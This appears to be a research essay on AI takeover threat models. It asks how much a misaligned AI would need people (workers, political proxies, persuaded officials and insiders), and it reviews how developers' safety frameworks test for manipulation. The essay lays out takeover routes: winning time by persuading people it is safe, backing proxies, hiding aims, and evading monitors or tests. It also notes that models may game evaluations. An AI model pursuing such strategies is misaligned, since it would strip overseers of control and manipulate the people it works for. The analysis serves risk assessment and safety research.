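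Hardware and shutdown matter in every route, so they come closest to being shared steps, which can affect the total risk much more than a step in a single route. Hardware depends on many people in separate firms, each doing one job for a wage. Only a handful of people could order a shutdown, but they could reconsider whether to do so at any time. People's tendency to leave things as they are helps the AI, but it still has to avoid being shut down each time something alarms them.

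### The people who keep the machines running

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could do without human labour. Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluator METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. It would have to run its own mines, power plants and chip factories. She thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks the chance of that happening within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

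Lee's main reason is that machines take longer to spread through the physical world than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written about small robots that delivered lunch around a university campus. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. He also thinks humanoid robots lack anything as good as a human hand and would break down too often to be worth using. Cotra thinks software limits these robots more than their bodies do. If she is right, progress in AI would itself remove much of the obstacle.

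Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need before it became self-sufficient. Cotra suggests that a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the job that robots can't. He accepts that an AI could direct a society of such workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

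Some of these workers would be much harder to replace than others. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of technicians know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work it out by experiment.

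*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that being able to refuse this work protects people only for now. Clark therefore treats progress towards self-sufficient AI as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing. But workers who suspect nothing won't use that power.

### The human-proxy argument

An AI might get past several of these decisions at once by putting its own supporter in charge of a country. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this would take only slightly more persuasive ability than people have. When a friend argued that society would resist, the writer pointed to powerful historical figures and said that a superintelligence could do whatever they had done.

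In the post's scenario, an AI picks several ambitious people, helps each gain power, and gives more help to those who make progress. Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon show that one person can take over a country. Other people limited what these men could do, but dictators have still ordered enormous projects, such as Stalin's atomic bomb program. A dictator working for an AI could have the factories and robots built that would let the AI do without people.

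The post suggests that the AI could start by winning over the heads of AI companies. They already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards things they helped make. Enormous numbers of people talk to their models, which also write code that runs almost everywhere, so just one of these leaders could give the AI wide reach.

The writer doesn't expect an AI to take over through human proxies, because a superintelligence would probably have quicker methods. The argument is meant to show that such a takeover is possible, and history supports that. History gives much weaker support to the claim that an AI could do it reliably.

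### What successful dictators can't show

According to the post, most dictators wanted power unusually badly, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance. Such ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, so it must help people gain power. This is a response to the objection that dictators were lucky to live at a time when they could succeed.

Craving power probably helps a person become a dictator, but even an enormous advantage can leave the odds very poor. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 1% of whom crave absolute power, and one adult becomes dictator. If there is a 95% chance that the dictator comes from that 1%, then craving power makes a person about 1,900 times more likely to succeed. Each of the 500,000 power-hungry people still has only about one chance in 526,000. An AI that backed a thousand of them at random would have a 0.2% chance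 of backing the winner. It would choose more carefully and help the people it chose, but studying successful dictators doesn't show how much difference this would make, because it leaves out everyone who tried the same things and failed.

Even Lenin didn't see his opportunity coming. In January 1917, less than two months before the tsar fell, he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution.

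Records of coups include many failures, and they look more encouraging for a plotter. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 were conspiracies that never became attempts. So 54% of attempts succeeded, or 41% of all recorded plots. *coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950 and also finds that about half succeeded.

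But these attempts are a selected sample too. They happened in only about 4% of more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Coups are usually the work of officers who already command troops, and sensible officers wait until they expect to win. Plots that people abandoned in secret aren't in the records. Success also varies widely by country. In the second count, plotters succeeded in 11 of 23 attempts in Bolivia and none of 13 in Venezuela. A proxy with no troops in a stable country should expect much worse odds than one in two.

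An AI could also wait for a good moment. According to the post, Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could likewise keep failing until it got one. In the post's view, AI will probably help cause a crisis anyway, for example by putting many people out of work. This is a reasonable answer to the statistics, although waiting would also be risky for an AI.

### Proxies who stop cooperating

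Lenin was in some ways a proxy himself. The German government wanted Russia out of the First World War, so it funded his party and, in April 1917, let him cross Germany by train on his way home from exile. Lenin took power that November and made peace the following March. But his government then tried to spread revolution to Germany. In November 1918 Germany expelled the Soviet ambassador for supporting revolutionaries, and within days a revolution had overthrown the Kaiser.

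The United States often had similar trouble. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke studied its attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, 64 of which were covert. She found that most of the covert operations didn't stay secret, according to War on the Rocks (2019). A review in The Austrian cites her book's finding that 39 of the 64 failed to replace their targets. Even when US-backed forces took power, relations with their country didn't improve as planned.

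This is the closest thing to a real test of backing many proxies, and the results suggest mixed prospects for an AI. A backer that succeeded in 25 cases out of 64 could expect to take over several countries. But the United States had an army, embassies and a large budget, and it could survive 39 failures because nobody could switch it off. An AI might be shut down the first time it was exposed. It could reduce that risk by not telling its proxies what they were working for, but then it couldn't count on their loyalty when they found out.

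The post suggests that modern surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, and an AI might also use it to watch its proxies. That would work best if the AI already ran the surveillance and the dictator couldn't replace the AI. A dictator who had other police, or another company's AI, could turn against the AI that had helped him, much as Lenin turned against Germany.

### Would a company's leader be enough?

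The leader of an AI company faces fewer obstacles than a would-be dictator because he already holds his position, but he also depends on other people. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and almost all of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. An AI that had won over only the leader would still have to deal with the board, which can remove him at least briefly, and the employees, who can overrule the board.

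Employees who like their leader might unknowingly protect an AI's proxy, as long as they saw nothing wrong. They would probably react differently if told to put spyware in the company's products, which the post imagines as one use of a captured company. The AI might need fewer employees to cooperate if it already did most of the programming, as Claude does at Anthropic. But security researchers outside the company would still examine what it released, and governments and large customers could stop using its products.

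A company's leader could also help an AI without being devoted to it. A leader who believed the AI was safe would have good commercial reasons to sell it, give it more computing power and defend it from critics. The evaluators' decision to call the AI safe would then matter much more than the AI's relationship with the leader.

### Societies that adapt

The writer's friend thought there was something like an efficient market for power, and in such a market bargains disappear because other people have already bought them. Likewise, if there were an easy way to gain power, somebody would probably have used it already, and others would have learned to block it. The friend contrasted people, who notice when something strange is happening and push back, with a computer, which can work normally one minute and be under an intruder's control the next.

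Societies can learn from past takeovers. West Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, was designed to prevent a repeat of the 1930s. It lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, and lets the constitutional court ban parties that seek to destroy democracy. But Germans wrote those rules after Hitler had taken over and lost a war. Learning from experience would help much less against a takeover that nobody could reverse, although people might learn from an AI's failed attempts.

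Rival AIs could also increase competition for power. One commenter on the post suggests that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and it might end up more evenly spread. The same commenter says the few who own the most expensive machines could instead use them to gain power over everyone else. The outcome would depend partly on whether the most persuasive AI was available to the public or only to its developer.

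### Winning time

Another commenter asks what an extremely persuasive AI would do with a country if it couldn't run civilisation without people. It would need to keep the farms, power stations and hospitals going for its workers. The commenter wonders how such an AI would differ from a human chief executive who imposed a set of values and convinced everybody to live by them.

The reply in the same discussion is that such an AI would gain the time it needed by persuading people it was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could run everything, and then take over. This is a good answer, since an AI that still needs people may only need them to keep doing what they were already doing. Companies are trying to automate factories because it is profitable, and Cotra expects the demand for AI chips to add to the pressure to automate.

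How much persuasion this takes depends on how long the AI has to wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that people discover its aims or decide to stop it for some other reason. It would then have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of lasting ten years, which is Cotra's estimate for self-sufficiency, and about an 8% chance of lasting Lee's 50 years. Waiting 50 years would also mean dealing with about a dozen US presidential terms instead of at most a few, and each new president could bring in advisers who had never met the AI and had no obligation to it.

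An AI that had to wait ten years might need only a good reputation and a few loyal officials, but over 50 years it would need something that outlasted individual friendships, such as a law, an institution, a religion or an economy that depended on the AI.

### A few people or millions

To win over a few people, an AI needs time and private access to them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how this might happen to a busy politician. The politician once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI has been right about many other things since. One day it falsely claims that a trusted human adviser is secretly working against the politician. By then the politician's staff and the people who write the reports the politician reads also use the AI, so several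 apparently independent sources support the claim.

The politician in this story has reason to trust the AI even without finding it charming, because it has a good record and ignoring it has gone badly. The post argues that officials who distrusted such an AI would also fall behind rivals who trusted it. It assumes an AI that does every remote job better than people, and claims only that such an AI could persuade most people of something slightly outside the mainstream, not of something like 1 + 1 = 3.

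Human experts are often biased too, and democracies have survived relying on their advice. Politicians can ask for a second opinion, and they usually understand enough to question a recommendation. The danger would be greater if the AI also summarised their documents, chose what they read and advised everyone they might ask. The post suggests having rival AIs catch one another's lies, and not letting one AI share a large memory across the whole government. Both would help only if the rivals didn't cooperate with one another and officials listened to them.

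Dull competence can get someone close to power, as it did for the East German spy Günter Guillaume. He moved to West Germany in 1956 posing as a refugee, worked his way up through the Social Democratic Party, and became a personal aide to the chancellor, Willy Brandt. He was known as hard-working rather than inspiring, and he gained Brandt's confidence over years. But when West Germany arrested him in 1974, Brandt resigned. This undid much of the benefit of the spying, because East Germany lost a chancellor whose policies had been good for it.

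Unlike a private plan, a public campaign to persuade millions of people gives journalists and opponents something to examine and answer. Most people also ignore such campaigns, as happened with the campaign chatbots. However, a public campaign can succeed despite many refusals. A candidate can lose 49% of the vote and still win, while one official who refuses and calls the police could end a private plan.

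The number of officials who have to agree also matters. Suppose an AI approaches three officials and has an independent 50% chance of persuading each one. It has a seven in eight chance of persuading at least one of them, but only a one in eight chance of persuading all three. An organisation can therefore make itself much harder to influence by requiring several people to approve an important decision, especially if they get their information from different places. If they all rely on the same AI for advice, their decisions are no longer independent, and the rule protects the organisation much less.

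### The most susceptible person

If an AI needs only one accomplice, the average effect of a conversation matters less than how much the effect varies from person to person. Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 13 points on average, about as much as AI did in the British experiments. If the effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the most susceptible person in a group of 20 will typically move by about 22 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that person will typically move by about 50.

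These cases are hard to distinguish in experiments. Researchers can't observe the same person's answer both with and without the conversation, so they compare groups. Someone whose answer moves by 50 points might have been deeply persuaded, or might have misread the question the first time. Testing the same people repeatedly would help, but it wouldn't show who would break the law for an AI.

A small group might also contain nobody suitable, since employers screen people for sensitive jobs. Staff at an AI company might be more trusting of AI than the public, or more alert to its tricks. The AI would have to find the right person without alarming the others, and average results don't show how well it could do that.

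Sometimes a person with the right access volunteers. In April 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was short of money, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. The Soviets didn't have to charm him or even find him. Over the next nine years he betrayed many of the CIA's Soviet agents, at least ten of whom were executed, and he passed two lie-detector tests before the FBI arrested him. Most of his colleagues would presumably have refused any Soviet offer, but their loyalty didn't protect the agents whose names he knew.

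## Do developers and regulators test for the right abilities?

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, and they choose tests based on how they expect things to go wrong. A company worried about propaganda measures how far a model can shift opinions, while one worried about models deceiving their developers tests for stealth. Neither has much reason to test whether a model could hire contractors and keep them working, though an AI attempting a takeover may need that ability more than eloquence.

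### How a safety framework works

Companies set out their main tests in a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities and gives each a threshold that triggers safeguards. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

The developer first describes how an ability could lead to severe harm, then designs tests for it. If a model reaches the threshold for that ability, the developer has to protect the model's weights better or find ways to block dangerous uses, usually before release. At the highest thresholds, the developer may have to stop development. It can also test for abilities that aren't on its list, but a bad result on those tests doesn't require it to act.

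Thresholds can affect what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra system might have reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning training run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. It did so partly because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had no threshold for persuasion, which it had taken off its list the year before.

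### OpenAI

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2023, tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion and reduced the list to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI gave several reasons for dropping persuasion. It already banned the use of its products for political campaigning and investigated misuse, and it thought that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It also said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for tracking, of which there are five:

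1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would be new, in that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. People would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

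OpenAI didn't say which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. A manipulated election might fail the third, since it need not kill anyone, and the fifth, since voters can change their minds. A takeover would meet both, so whether persuasion belongs on OpenAI's list depends largely on whether an AI would need it to take over.

OpenAI partly brought persuasion back in May 2026, under the name of harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers manipulation along with cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

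OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the older framework, mainly because of what its models could now do in cybersecurity.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It said people could misuse a very manipulative model to change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports.

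The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the manipulation threshold, though the company calls it exploratory. The framework recommends the same security for a model that reaches this threshold as for one that could greatly help with cyber attacks, and more security for one that could speed up or automate AI research. The stated reason is that manipulation would do harm more slowly and that society has ways to defend itself.

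Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse by people, not as something an AI might do for its own ends. Its safeguards for using a model that can manipulate people apply only when the company releases the model externally. If a model manipulated Google's own engineers, that would come under the separate rules for misalignment. The lowest level in those rules depends on whether a model understands its situation and can get round basic oversight, with no mention of persuasion.

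The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for persuasion or cyber operations. The policy treats manipulation as one thing a misaligned model might do, and a developer might have to show that its models don't tend to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users".

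Anthropic also warns that AI systems could end up doing much of the research behind safety assessments, and might then tamper with the evidence. Anthropic (2026) describes a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which was first published in December 2025 and covers both harmful manipulation and cyber attacks.

| Company | Persuasion or manipulation | Cyber operations | AI research |
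|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No threshold since April 2025; a listed risk without tiers since May 2026 | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | One exploratory threshold, for misuse by people | One threshold | Two thresholds |
| Anthropic | Part of the misalignment threshold; also in the compliance framework | No threshold in the main policy; in the compliance framework | One threshold |

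Safety frameworks have weaknesses beyond how they handle manipulation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave them a median score of 16% for identifying risks and found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April update an improvement but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. A manipulation threshold means less if the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the model has reached it.

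### The EU's code of practice

European rules probably explain much of why OpenAI brought manipulation back. Developers can adopt the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it was signing the code, and Anthropic said that it intended to.

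The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, get access to models or recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The EU approach can cover a wider range of targets than OpenAI's examples do. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, defines harmful manipulation as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". An AI that spent a year winning over one minister would fit that definition.

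METR also sets tiers for every risk, so the Commission might expect more from OpenAI than a promise to monitor. But nobody has settled what a good assessment looks like. Companies that signed the code have been discussing with the Commission how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### What the tests measure

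Some companies now report on manipulation when they release a model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) includes an assessment of it, and Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also covers it. xAI groups manipulation with weapons and cyber attacks as an ability that people could use for good or harm, and discusses loss of control in a different part of the card.

Google DeepMind (2026) explained its method in March. Researchers recruit participants, record their attitudes and randomly divide them into three groups. One is a comparison group that doesn't use AI. The other two talk to a model that the researchers have steered, explicitly or less explicitly. Afterwards the researchers measure the participants' attitudes again, check whether participants will act on those attitudes, and tell them what the study was about. The tests measure efficacy (how well a model's manipulation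 works) and propensity (how readily it manipulates).

It is useful to measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, because a model could score high on one and low on the other. Checking what people do as well as what they think also improves on a simple opinion survey. But a model with aims of its own might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Anthropic accepts that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance as a subject for research.

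The tests are most thorough for the lowest of the five levels of social demand, where an AI needs no one's cooperation. Cyber tests measure fairly directly what an AI could do at that level. Manipulation tests measure influence over strangers, and companies use them mostly to judge the danger of large campaigns, although shifting opinion by a few points is far from winning a mass following. The levels between no cooperation and a mass following get less attention.

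Paying and directing contractors is the clearest gap. OpenAI lists acquiring resources and tricking people during a cyber attack, but only within broader research categories, which have no thresholds. Acquiring resources also isn't the same as managing people. Trials such as Andon Labs' shops come closer to testing this, since the AI has to recruit staff and deal with those who come late, but none of the three companies has a threshold for managing people.

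A test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give a model a budget and a harmless physical task that needed several trades, such as building and wiring a greenhouse in another city, and record the cost, the mistakes and how often workers asked what the job was for. They could then repeat the test, telling each worker only part of the plan. The workers would get ordinary pay for ordinary work, so the test would raise fewer ethical problems than most manipulation experiments.

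The effects of long relationships are harder to test. A study that measures attitudes before and after a conversation can't show what someone would do for an AI after relying on it for six months. Companies could learn something from their own staff, who already work with these models every day. They could ask for volunteers and, at an unannounced time in the next year, have a model ask each of them to bend a minor rule, much like the fake phishing emails that many employers send.

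Even a good test of this kind could miss an AI's influence over a few insiders. Suppose a model could win over one employee in 1,000. It would win over nobody in a test on 200 people about 82% of the time (0.999^200), but if it approached all 1,000 people at a company, it would have about a 63% chance of winning over at least one. Zero successes in 200 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.5%. Some of the people approached would report it, as with calls to a help desk, so testers should count reports as well as successes.

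### A threshold for persuasion, or rules and monitoring?

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* complained that the company was downgrading and excluding "key risk areas". The best argument for a persuasion threshold is that the first people a new model could influence are the developers and evaluators who work with it before release, and monitoring the public's conversations can't protect them. A threshold also commits the company in advance, when it has less reason to explain away a bad result. And if several routes to takeover require winning over the same people, one safeguard against manipulation would help block all of those routes.

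A threshold for persuasion is hard to set. AI has already beaten professional canvassers in text conversations, so a threshold at that level would have been crossed with little sign of severe harm. Google DeepMind's wording avoids this problem by requiring harm "at severe scale", but measuring how much a model shifts opinions in a study doesn't show how close it is to causing such harm.

One reason for usage rules and monitoring is that persuasion has many good uses. Talking someone into taking their medicine requires much the same skill as talking them into a fraud, so a company can't easily remove one ability and keep the other. The harm also depends on who the audience is and how large it is, which a company can see only after release. Large campaigns leave traces, such as thousands of similar messages from linked accounts. OpenAI also supports technical standards and laws for showing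 where AI-generated content came from, which could help against other companies' models too.

But usage rules apply to customers, not to a misaligned model. Monitoring also fails if the company can't see the conversations, as when somebody has stolen the model or it has copied itself elsewhere. A company could use both approaches, and Google DeepMind lists monitoring as a possible safeguard for a model that reaches its threshold.

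Each approach could fail badly if a takeover happened in a way its supporters didn't expect. People who focus on persuasion might be reassured by a model that failed every manipulation test and give it more access, even though it could still break into computers, pay contractors or take over work that people were glad to hand it. People who rely on monitoring expect manipulation to look like a campaign. They might overlook an AI that spent months helping an engineer with her work and then asked her to skip a security check, because almost all of their conversation would be about the work.

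Treating manipulation as a symptom of misalignment has a different weakness. A perfectly obedient model could help an ambitious official manipulate his colleagues, and an evaluator looking for signs of the model's own aims would find none.
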